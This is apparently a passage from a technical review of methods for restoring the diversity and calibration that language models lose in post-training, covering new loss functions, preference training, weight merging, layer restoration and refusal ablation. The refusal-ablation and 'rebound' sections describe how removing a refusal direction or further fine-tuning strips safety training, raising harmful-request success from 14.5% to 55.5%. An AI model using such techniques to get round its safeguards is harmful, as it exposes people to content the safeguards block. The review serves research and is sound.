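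Klypa and Cherednichenko blame two processes: the model forgets what it learned in pretraining, and it neglects rare patterns in the new data. Their alternative to cross-entropy, Tempered Focal (TOFU) loss, addresses both. It gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so rarer ones have more influence. It is also computed on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so the copy can fit the data closely while the original probabilities stay more spread out. With TOFU, Phi-4 had an overlap of 21.8 on short instructions and a rating of 4.1.

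This gain comes with a poorer match to the data. Suppose the responses to a prompt split 90 to 10 and the sharpening squares the model's probabilities and rescales them. The loss computed from the sharpened probabilities is lowest when the model itself gives 75 to 25, because squaring and rescaling that split produces 90 to 10. This may suit a developer who wants more variety than the data contain, but someone who wants a model to reproduce survey results would do better to train with ordinary cross-entropy on answers from many people.

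Klypa and Cherednichenko also compared training objectives on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts that each have many good answers. TOFU produced the most functionally distinct responses, so the improvement goes beyond wording. But their experiments mostly concern how to lose less diversity during SFT, rather than how to recover diversity that earlier training removed.

### Reintroducing the base model's answers

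Developers who want varied responses to open-ended requests seldom have thousands of human answers to each request, but many have the base model. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) uses the base model to generate answers that the assistant has stopped giving. Its method, ReDiPO, turns those answers into training pairs for DPO. By contrast, the retraining that regained a median of 40% of Olmo 3's lost diversity was not intended to restore diversity.

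For each of about 5,500 prompts, such as requests for ideas or creative writing, the researchers drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the assistant. The assistant then rewrote each base response in its own style, with instructions to keep the subject, stance and facts. The researchers removed responses that a GPT model flagged as unsafe and any that a reward model scored more than 15% below the average for the assistant's responses to that prompt.

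Each remaining response *r* received a diversity score based on its nearest neighbour among the other responses to the prompt:

$$D(r)=1-\max_{r'\neq r}\,\mathrm{sim}(r,r')$$

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings. A response scores low if even one other response closely resembles it. Samuel and colleagues formed pairs from responses with similar reward scores and labelled the one with the higher diversity score as preferred. They kept the quarter of the pairs with the largest differences in diversity and ran ordinary DPO on the assistant. Matching the pairs on quality means that the assistant mostly learns to prefer the less repetitive of two acceptable answers.

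The next table gives scores before and after ReDiPO, starting with the number of functionally distinct responses among ten on NoveltyBench. IFEval is the percentage of prompts for which the model followed all checkable instructions, MT-Bench is a judge model's 1-to-10 rating of conversations, and HarmBench is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Base | Assistant | ReDiPO | Gap closed | IFEval | MT-Bench | HarmBench |
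|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 | 55% | 81.7 → 81.2 | 7.45 → 7.04 | 4.2 → 2.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 | 72% | 82.3 → 84.3 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 10.4 → 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 | 62% | 74.3 → 68.4 | 6.48 → 6.59 | 22.5 → 19.2 |

ReDiPO closed between 55% and 72% of the gap to the base model. When asked ten times to name a style of combat sport, the Llama assistant answered boxing eight times, karate once and judo once. After ReDiPO, it answered boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. The effective number of answers rose from 1.5 to 3.8.

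The clearest loss is Llama's drop of six percentage points on IFEval. Ordinary DPO on pairs that differed in quality lowered the same score by ten points, so some of the damage may come from further preference training of any kind. Qwen's conversation rating fell by 0.41, which is within the margin of error. The drops in the HarmBench figures are also within the margin of error, so they show no harm to safety but do not establish an improvement.

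Closing the whole gap might not be desirable, because NoveltyBench's count of distinct responses includes bad ones, and base models produce many. The Qwen base model sometimes wrote nothing or incoherent text. Its score of 8.78 therefore overstates how many good answers the assistant had lost, and the 55% may understate how much useful variety ReDiPO recovered. The benchmark also measures usefulness, which would help to show how much, but Samuel and colleagues report only the count.

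In ablations on OLMo-3-7B, choosing pairs at random left the score at 5.76, close to the assistant's original 5.57. Training on the base responses without rewriting them gave 6.64. Removing the quality filter or the requirement for similar reward scores still gave a score of about 7.2, although most of the other scores fell slightly.

None of these ablations removed all of the base model's answers, so the role of those answers is less certain than the method's rationale suggests. The same pair selection might work nearly as well on 32 responses from the assistant alone. A small check of the rewriting step adds to this doubt. One of the researchers compared 30 rewritten responses per model with the originals and judged that the topic was fully preserved in 24 for Llama, 21 for OLMo and 15 for Qwen. Where the Qwen base model had written nothing coherent, any topic in the rewrite must have come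 from the assistant.

Samuel and colleagues also tried system prompts that told the assistants to be original or avoid obvious answers. These raised the number of distinct responses to 3.75 for Qwen, 6.34 for OLMo and 5.21 for Llama, well below the numbers for ReDiPO. They didn't test asking for several answers at once, which had recovered far more variety in other studies.

ReDiPO has no target distribution. Its preference labels favor answers that differ from the others, however often the base model gave them. If the base model answered "boxing" half the time for good reason, ReDiPO would still push the assistant away from that answer. The method therefore improves a score by recovering some kinds of answer, but it does not restore how often the base model gave them.

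### Where the missing variety comes from

A model can also learn from its own varied responses, without human data or a base model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), a form of reinforcement learning for released assistants. The model answers each prompt under six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3". Each response earns a bonus for how much it differs from the most similar of the other five, but only if it passes a quality threshold based on the original model's responses to the same prompt. Penalties discourage the model from making responses different merely by making them too long or switching language.

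When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B gave 18 distinct shades before this training and 40 after it. The original model gave 16 when prompted to generate its own random string. On tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, semantic diversity rose by 156%, and average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose by about ten percentage points.

The added variety depends on including role numbers in the prompt. Without them, the model is meant to behave as it did before, which suits questions with one right answer. An ordinary request for a story would therefore gain little unless software added a role number automatically. ReDiPO instead changes the model's default behavior, so users get more varied answers without a special prompt.

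The source of the answers limits what each approach can recover. MoDA can reward only responses that the assistant produces during training. If a good answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, six samples per prompt will almost never include it. The model could still reach that answer indirectly by learning to be more inventive in general. Samples from the base model can supply answers that the assistant would never give on its own, if the assistant can rewrite them without losing their content.

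Human data may include answers that neither model would produce. It also shows how common each answer should be, so Skobelev and colleagues could aim to match those frequencies, not just raise a score. But this requires many answers to the same question or from the same source. Surveys and programming contests provide them, but most everyday requests don't. Spectrum Tuning reduces this problem by training a model on many sources at once, so that it can apply what it learns to new ones.

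Samuel and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tested ReDiPO against DDPO, a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs whose preferred response is unusual. Both methods used the same 5,500 creative-writing prompts with Qwen3-4B, but DDPO learned from stories that people had written. The DDPO model gave 6.8 distinct responses out of ten, compared with 5.9 for ReDiPO. However, it followed all checkable instructions on only 57% of prompts, compared with 82% for ReDiPO, and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5%.

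The human stories may have pulled the model away from the assistant's style, which ReDiPO's rewriting step preserves. But the two methods also use different training objectives, so the source of the responses may not explain the difference. Running ReDiPO's procedure separately on human, base-model and assistant responses, with the same number of pairs from each, would show how much the source matters.

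## Editing the weights by merging, layer restoration and refusal ablation

Anyone who has the base model's weights can put some of them back into the assistant by averaging the two models' weights or replacing whole layers. This uses the base model more directly than training the assistant on its sampled answers, and needs no further training. A third edit, refusal ablation, doesn't use the base model. It removes one result of post-training, the tendency to refuse requests, and might restore calibration or variety as a side effect.

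### Averaging two sets of weights

A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Merging by interpolation takes a weighted average of each pair, as Jang and colleagues did to isolate the effect of the weights:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

The merged model is the base model at λ = 0 and the post-trained model at λ = 1. A weight that is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the post-trained model becomes 0.29 at λ = 0.9.

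Averaging weights is not the same as averaging answers. If the two models are close together, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens change roughly in proportion to λ. The merged probabilities are then roughly

$$p_\lambda(y)\propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,p_{\text{post}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

If the post-trained model had reached the RLHF optimum, with the base model as its reference, substituting the formula for that optimum would give *p*<sub>λ</sub> ∝ *p*<sub>base</sub> exp(λ*r*/β). RLHF would have produced the same distribution with a penalty of β/λ, so merging would act like a stronger penalty applied after training. In the earlier example with three responses, a λ of 0.5 changes their probabilities from 0.919, 0.075 and 0.007 to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The effective number of responses rises from 1.2 to 1.5, compared with 2.6 in the reference.

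Real models differ from this description because SFT comes between the base model and RLHF, and because the approximation holds better for single tokens than for whole responses. The description still shows how merging differs from changing the temperature. A merge can change which answer is most likely, so it can raise or lower accuracy as well as confidence.

### Calibration between the two models

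Hu and colleagues merged pairs of models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B at λ = 0.9. The last two rows cover instruction-following (IFEval) and the hardest competition problems in MATH.

| Measure | Base | Merge, λ = 0.9 | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH accuracy (%) | 46.5 | 51.0 | 50.7 |
| BBH ECE | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.198 |
| GPQA accuracy (%) | 31.5 | 32.4 | 29.1 |
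| GPQA ECE | 0.058 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | 32.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| MMLU-Pro ECE | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.191 |
| IFEval (%) | 7.8 | 39.2 | 73.0 |
| Hardest MATH problems (%) | 5.9 | 15.3 | 19.9 |

The merge gave the base model only a tenth of the weight, but it removed 72% of the increase in ECE on BBH and over 90% on the other two exams. Accuracy did not fall on any of the three, and the 0.3-point gain on BBH is too small to matter. However, the merged model followed instructions only about half as often and solved fewer hard maths problems.

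Calibration returned more gradually in Gemma-3-12B. ToxiGen, in the last column, is a test of toxicity on which higher scores are safer.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | Hardest MATH problems (%) | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
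| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

Hu and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a simple default. For Gemma, that setting gives better MMLU-Pro accuracy than either parent and removes about half of the added calibration error. It also lowers the IFEval score by 30 points and the MATH score by 13, so the recommendation suits multiple-choice exams better than ordinary use as an assistant.

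The benefit grew with model size. On MMLU-Pro, the best merge beat the post-trained model by less than one point for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and by more than four points for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. The gains were larger partly because post-training had lowered the accuracy of the two larger models. Their best merges beat the better of the two models being merged by 1.9 and 2.5 points. Larger models were also less sensitive to the exact value of λ.

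### A jump near the post-trained model

The change in weights may not explain all of the improvement. In all seven pairs with full results, ECE on MMLU-Pro rose more between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 than over any earlier step of the same size. For Llama, it stayed between 0.048 and 0.064 at every merge, then rose to 0.191 at λ = 1. A difference in how the merged and post-trained models receive their prompts can cause a sudden change like this, although a smooth change in weights can too.

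The IFEval scores are a stronger reason for suspicion. Hu and colleagues mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights, and compared it with the straight-line average above. For Qwen2.5-7B at λ = 0.6, the two methods produced almost identical models by most measures, with MMLU-Pro accuracies of 45.5% and 45.6% and ECEs of 0.171 and 0.169. But spherical interpolation scored 53% on IFEval, while the straight-line average scored 33%. A difference in a setting outside the weights, such as the chat template or the rule for ending a response, could explain that gap.

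The same kind of setting could affect calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the chat template caused about half of the increase in ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. If the post-trained models received a template and the merges did not, both the benefit of merging and the loss in instruction following would look larger than they were. Testing every model with the same prompts, template and stopping rule would show whether these settings explain part of the difference.

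Gemma's ECE fell steadily from 0.430 to 0.079 as λ decreased from 0.9 to 0.1. A fixed difference in format would not produce this trend.

### Variety, survey answers and toxicity

Merging also affected the variety of answers. On a selection of NoveltyBench prompts, the base version of Gemma-3-12B gave more varied but less useful answers than the post-trained version, which was repetitive. Intermediate merges of the two combined usefulness and variety better than a linear tradeoff between them would have.

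SimBench tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers, using 20 datasets from the social and behavioural sciences. The best merge scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the post-trained model and 7.7 for the base model. The merge therefore matched human answers modestly better than the post-trained model did, without returning to the base model's distribution, which matched them worst.

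On this test, base models are generally more accurate on questions that divide people, while post-trained models are more accurate where most people agree (*SimBench*, 2025). A merge of the two can beat both parents if it keeps some of each strength, though the overall score doesn't show whether this is what happened.

Toxicity rose towards the base model's level, and most of the change came early. With the first tenth of base weight, Gemma's ToxiGen score fell from 86.4 to 58.2, about two thirds of the way to the base model's 43.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 82.8 to 58.1, already below its base model's 60.3. A change of prompt format could also have exaggerated this sudden drop.

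Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new risk, because no merge is less safe than a base model that anyone can download. Their figures for Qwen don't quite support this, since all nine merges scored slightly worse on toxicity than the base model. Even with equal toxicity scores, a merged model could still pose more risk, because it follows instructions better than a base model does. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, merges of both models scored up to about two points higher than either parent.

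### Why averaged weights still work

Averaging the weights of two separately trained neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly. Consider a tiny network whose output is the product of two weights. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Fine-tuning changes the weights less, so a model and its fine-tuned version can be averaged more safely. If fine-tuning moves (2, 3) to (2.2, 3.1), the output rises from 6 to 6.82, and the average of the original and fine-tuned weights gives 6.405, almost exactly halfway between the two outputs.

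Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected if the loss does not rise sharply on the straight line between them. They can measure this with the height of the barrier:

$$B=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Bigl[L(\theta(\lambda))-(1-\lambda)L(\theta_{\text{base}})-\lambda L(\theta_{\text{post}})\Bigr]$$

where *L* is the loss. A barrier near zero means that no merge is much worse than a weighted average of its parents' losses.

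Hu and colleagues attribute merging's success to this connectivity. They suggest that post-training moves a model into a sharp minimum, where small changes in the weights raise the loss steeply and confidence is high. The base model sits in a broader, flatter region. Moving the weights back towards that region should improve calibration, since earlier research links flat minima to better calibration and generalisation.

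This is an interpretation, and Hu and colleagues report no measurements of sharpness or of the barrier. Consistent with connectivity, accuracy on MMLU-Pro does not dip between the parents. But the lower ECE can be explained without flat regions. If confidence rises steadily from one parent to the other while accuracy barely changes, any point between them will have an intermediate ECE. Surprisingly, some merges are more accurate than both parents, which connectivity alone doesn't predict. The parents may make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel in the average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal theory of this.

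Extrapolating past the post-trained model worsens both accuracy and calibration. At λ = 1.5, Gemma-3-12B's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 39.8% to 29.5%, and its ECE rose from 0.533 to 0.608.

### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint

Weights saved earlier in the same training run can also help restore lost variety. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes over 30,000 maths examples. They then averaged the final weights equally with those saved after the first pass.

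They measured Pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability ρ on a single attempt,

$$\mathrm{Pass@}k=1-(1-\rho)^k$$

As SFT continued, Pass@1 kept rising, but Pass@*k* for larger *k* peaked early and then fell. The averaged model recovered almost all of this loss and also had a higher Pass@1.

A model can improve on single attempts and get worse over many because its success becomes less even. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time. Its Pass@1 is 50% and its Pass@4 is 94%. A second model always solves the first problem and solves the second only 10% of the time. Its Pass@1 is higher, at 55%, but its Pass@4 is only 67%, because it keeps repeating the same wrong answer to the second problem. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two influences:

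$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Pass@}k]\le 1-\Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}[1-\rho]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\rho)\Bigr)^{k/2}$$

The first term inside the outer brackets is the square of the average failure rate, and the second measures how much success varies between problems. Longer SFT reduced the first and increased the second. A high temperature did the reverse, making success more even but adding mistakes. Averaging the weights reduced both. The ordinary SFT model did not match the final averaged model's Pass@*k* at any temperature in the comparison.

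The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching a higher Pass@1 with less data. Dang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to restore variety before that stage. In a simplified setting with several equally good answers, they prove that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, run without a KL penalty, end up always choosing the same answer. With a penalty, one of these algorithms keeps rare answers rare, as the RLHF optimum does when rewards are equal.

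These experiments cover a narrower loss than the one from base model to finished assistant. The earlier checkpoint had already been through one pass of SFT, and most of the tests used small models trained and tested on the same kind of maths. But averaging also improved both measures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when it was trained on general reasoning examples and tested on competition maths. Pass@*k* requires only one right answer, so it doesn't show whether a model's correct solutions, or its stories, became more varied.

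### Restoring selected layers

Some layers of a language model may contribute more than others to how much post-training narrows its answers. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) tested this in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* with a method they call selective layer restoration, which copies a continuous run of layers from the base model into the post-trained model and leaves the rest unchanged.

To choose the run, they tried all the possible ones on 40 short prompts, such as a request for a random digit from 0 to 5 or a random letter from A to G. If *V* is the set of valid replies and *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for one of them, the scores for validity and diversity are

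$$Q=\sum_{v\in V}p(v),\qquad D=-\sum_{v\in V}\frac{p(v)}{Q}\log\frac{p(v)}{Q}$$

For example, a model might give the digit 3 a probability of 0.6, the digit 4 a probability of 0.3, and invalid replies the remaining 0.1. Its validity is 0.9 and its diversity is 0.64, compared with a maximum diversity of 1.79 for six equally likely digits.

The researchers picked the range of layers with the highest diversity among those that kept at least 90% of the post-trained model's validity. Counting from zero, these were layers 12–17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12–27 in Qwen2.5-7B and 17–27 in Gemma-2-9B. The search took at most about an hour per model on one graphics processor. They used the same random-character task to tune an ordinary average of the two models' weights.

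They then asked 40 open-ended questions, such as one asking for the name of a US national park, and collected 128 answers to each. Below, precision is the share of answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of the listed correct answers that appeared at least once.

| Model | Measure | Post-trained | Averaged weights | Restored layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Precision (%) | 98.6 | 98.1 | 96.8 |
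| Llama-3.1-8B | Coverage (%) | 20.4 | 28.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Precision (%) | 99.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage (%) | 8.6 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Precision (%) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Coverage (%) | 9.6 | 12.1 | 30.7 |

Restoring layers more than doubled coverage in every model and reduced precision by only about two points. The questions are very different from the random-character prompts, so the choice of layers evidently carries over to some other tasks.

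On poems, stories and jokes, layer restoration raised semantic diversity by an average of 42.5% and lowered a judge model's quality ratings by 2.1%. Ordinary weight averaging raised diversity by 27.3% and lowered quality by 6.0%. For poems by Llama, diversity rose from 0.144 to 0.240 with restored layers but only to 0.153 with averaged weights, at similar quality. One set of scores in these averages looks like a copying error, since all three versions of Qwen have exactly the same diversity for stories as for poems. The separate results at a temperature of 1.5 don't have this problem, and restoration also raised diversity by an average of about 42% there.

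Zhang and colleagues also report large gains on school maths problems. Given 64 attempts at each problem, Llama solved 66% of its test problems before restoration and 95% afterwards. This comparison favours the edited model, because the researchers chose only problems that the post-trained model had failed when always taking its most likely next token. If two equally good models each failed a tenth of all problems, independently of each other, the second would solve 90% of the problems the first had failed and would look much better on that set.

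### Which layers matter

To test whether location mattered, the researchers restored the same number of layers at the start or end of each model. Restoring early layers had almost no effect on variety. In Llama, restoring the last six layers raised coverage from 20% to only 27% and cut precision to 90%. Restoring the six middle layers did much better on both measures. The pattern was similar in Gemma.

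The result for Qwen can't be right as described. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so layers 12–27, which the chosen model restores, are its last 16. The control that restores the last 16 layers should therefore be the same model, but the paper reports a precision of 69.5% for the control and 97.8% for the chosen model. This leaves only the Llama and Gemma results as evidence that narrowing is located in particular layers.

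Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, instead took the lower layers, nearest the input, from the post-trained model and all the higher layers from the base model. They tried every dividing point in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters, generating ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in translation, summarisation, stories and dialogue.

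Semantic diversity generally moved towards the base model's level as the share of base layers grew, even when the researchers put the base layers at the bottom instead of the top. Variety of wording depended more on the arrangement, and some merges with post-trained lower layers used more varied wording than either parent. For Llama 2, merging gave a better balance of diversity and quality in translation and summarisation than changing the temperature of either parent. For Qwen, merging gave about the same balance of semantic diversity and quality as the base model did at various temperatures.

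Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain-text prompts without a chat template. In this format, the post-trained Qwen did worse than its base model at both translation and summarisation, so the merges' advantage over it is weak evidence about normal use. Their results with reversed layers are also in tension with the finding that early layers hardly matter, although Sumita and colleagues replaced up to nearly all the layers and used different tasks. The two studies agree that base layers can bring back variety, but not on where in the model post-training removed it.

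### What the base weights put back

Merging and layer restoration both need the base model's weights, so their success doesn't show that the post-trained model still holds the lost answers. Setting λ to zero would restore all of the base model's calibration and variety even if post-training had erased them completely. Mixing in a smaller share of the base weights still adds information from outside the post-trained model. Outsiders can't use either method on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

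Hu and colleagues show better calibration scores and a somewhat closer match to survey answers, and Zhang and colleagues show higher diversity at nearly the same quality, but neither result amounts to a return to the base model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues did not test the base models on the same writing tasks and questions, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the lost diversity was recovered.

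Methods that use only the post-trained model give better evidence of what it retains. Zhang and colleagues tried verbalized sampling, a prompt that requests several answers with probabilities, on the same open-ended questions. The prompt alone raised Qwen's coverage from 8.6% to 24.8%, slightly more than restoring 16 base layers did. Llama reached 36.5% with the prompt alone, 46.1% with restored layers alone and 64.3% with both. The post-trained models therefore retained at least part of what the base layers seem to restore.

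Dang and colleagues found something similar in maths. Four ordinary samples from Gemma-2-2B included a right answer on at most 67% of problems. Taking the model's four most probable final answers instead would have raised this to 83%. The extra right answers were already in the model's distribution, but ordinary samples repeated the same answers too often to include them.

Activation steering adds a chosen signal to a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing the weights. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) compares this method with its own weight edit. On a test of naming unrelated words, unedited models drew 25.5% of their output from their ten most frequent words. Steering cut this to 18.9%, and the weight edit cut it further. On tasks with longer responses, both methods reduced repetition by only 2% to 7%, so content improved less than vocabulary.

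### Refusal ablation and its side effects

Refusal ablation, also called abliteration, removes a direction inside the model that researchers associate with refusing requests. Studies usually call the unedited assistant the "base" model, even though it has been through post-training. Comparing it with the ablated version therefore does not show whether ablation moves the model towards what it was before post-training.

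*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the unedited and ablated versions of two assistants, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B. The models played a fund's research director and predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, over 18 weeks with five samples per prediction. Both unedited models completed every prediction without refusing, so any difference between the versions was a side effect of ablation.

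After ablation, average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by only 0.008 in Gemma, though the share of Gemma's predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Both models used fewer words of doubt, even though Gemma's average stated confidence had fallen slightly. They also predicted rises more often, by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 7 in Qwen.

Fafuła does not report ECE, so changes in calibration can only be roughly inferred. No version predicted the market with any skill, so added confidence was mostly overconfidence. Ablation therefore probably made Qwen's calibration worse and left Gemma's almost unchanged, which does not fit a general return to the base model.

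Ablation had a mixed effect on variety. In every version, ablated or not, all five samples agreed on the direction of a share in 91% to 95% of cases. Qwen's choice of time horizon became more varied, with one week chosen about 95% of the time before the edit and about 55% afterwards. However, these figures cover different shares and weeks, so repeated answers to one prompt may not have become more varied.

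These results come from one task in one language, with one ablated version of each model. The confidence findings are exploratory, because the measure Fafuła had planned in advance was close to zero in every version. The study does control for a chat template problem that may affect the merging results. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the correct one.

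Several models score lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a drop of 7.1 points, while scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval changed by at most one point. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) used a shortened version of the test and reports drops in all four of its models, from 0.5 points for a DeepSeek model to 9.6 for Qwen2.5. The smallest of these could be noise. TruthfulQA scores measure accuracy and don't measure calibration directly, but calibration would get worse if a model made more mistakes with the same confidence.

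No published study appears to compare a true base model, its post-trained version and an ablated version on expected calibration error (ECE) or output diversity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) comes closest because it includes all three kinds of model, but it tests their ability to report on their own internal states.

There is little reason to expect such a comparison to show a full recovery. Suppose a model refuses a request 80% of the time, tells one story 18% of the time and another 2%. If an edit removed only the refusals, the two stories would have probabilities of 90% and 10%. The first would still be nine times as likely as the second, and the effective number of responses would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 because refusal had counted as a separate response.

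Refusal ablation could bring back content that the model had avoided because it seemed sensitive. For example, in the study of criminal courts, a check for sanitised language flagged 12.3% of the unedited model's case summaries and 3.7% of the ablated model's. The same edit raised the success rate of harmful requests from 14.5% to 55.5%.

Most of the narrowing in a model's outputs is unrelated to refusal. A model that answers 42 whenever someone asks for a random number, or opens every story in the same village, is already complying with the request. SFT on uniform examples and rewards for typical text can produce these habits without teaching the model to refuse anything, so there is no reason to expect that removing refusals would make its answers more varied.

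## Whether earlier training leaves a lasting mark

Merging and layer restoration use the base model's weights, so they reveal little about how far an assistant's earlier training limits its later training. Two claims about that limit are easy to confuse, and both could be true of the same model. The first is that a post-trained model tends to drift back towards its base when trained further, which would make lost calibration and diversity easier to recover. The second is that earlier training still affects a model after its measured behaviour has returned to its starting point, in which case a recovered score would not show that those effects were gone.

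### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the term "elasticity" for this drift back towards the pretrained distribution, and divide it into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Rebound is a fine-tuned model's quick return towards that distribution when developers train it in the opposite direction.

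Their theory treats a language model as a file compressor. Coding software can store a token in about −log<sub>2</sub> *q* bits, where *q* is the model's probability for that token, so a lower next-token loss means a smaller file. Suppose one model compresses a huge pretraining dataset *D*<sub>1</sub> and a small alignment dataset *D*<sub>2</sub>, and someone adds a little unrelated data. Ji and colleagues prove that the model's compression of each dataset then changes at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

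$$\frac{\text{rate of change for } D_2}{\text{rate of change for } D_1}\approx\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

The result holds only up to a constant factor. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the same force stretches the stiffer spring less.

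The proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets as one pool, whereas developers train on them one after another. Suppose the pretraining data contain 10,000 answers to one kind of request, 10% of them polite, and the alignment data contain 1,000 answers, all polite. A model that learned the pool would be polite about 18% of the time. Ordinary SFT on the 1,000 alignment answers could make a real model polite almost every time, because the pretraining answers no longer appear in its training data. A pool also has no order, so the theorem can't explain any effect of the sequence of training stages.

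Ji and colleagues tested resistance by saving a model at three points during SFT and collecting each checkpoint's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 when the second checkpoint was trained on the first's responses and 0.202 in the other direction. In the closest comparison, the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721, respectively.

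However, the two directions use different target texts, so their losses are hard to compare. A lower loss may only mean that the earlier checkpoint's responses were easier to predict.

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster over the first negative examples and ended lower than those of models with less positive training. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that the models were back near the pretrained distribution.

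A pull towards the base model does not fully explain this pattern. The negative examples teach the opposite behaviour directly, so scores would fall even without any pull. And if each model returned at a speed proportional to its distance from the base, the model that started further away would never overtake the other. Models with more positive training may have learned more about writing film reviews, which would also help them learn to write hostile ones.

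The effect grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama checkpoints taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining showed the same trend. If elasticity causes this, larger models with more pretraining should be easier to return to their base distribution. But larger models often learn new things from fewer examples, which could also explain the faster fall.

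### Why narrow training is easier to undo

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) offer a different explanation of rebound, in which the diversity of a model's responses matters. Each step of SFT raises the scores of the tokens in the training data and lowers the scores of all tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. A response that dominates the model's output therefore has its score lowered the most.

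In their simplest case, a response is a single token and training on one token does not affect the scores of others. Let *S* be the probability of an aligned response, *c*<sub>+</sub> the collision probability among aligned responses and *c*<sub>−</sub> the collision probability among the rest. If the training data favour neither kind, one step changes *S* in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\,\bigl[(1-S)\,c_- - S\,c_+\bigr]$$

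Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time and *c*<sub>−</sub> is 0.1. If it always refuses in the same words, *c*<sub>+</sub> is 1 and the bracket is −0.89. If it has ten equally likely refusals, *c*<sub>+</sub> is 0.1 and the bracket is −0.08. The collapsed model loses its refusals about 11 times as fast.

Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of refusals: one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, refusals written by Qwen3-8B, and the same refusals rewritten in ten styles. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost their safety training faster when the refusals had been less varied, even when they started out equally safe. This happened whether the next stage of training used unsafe answers or Alpaca's general instructions.

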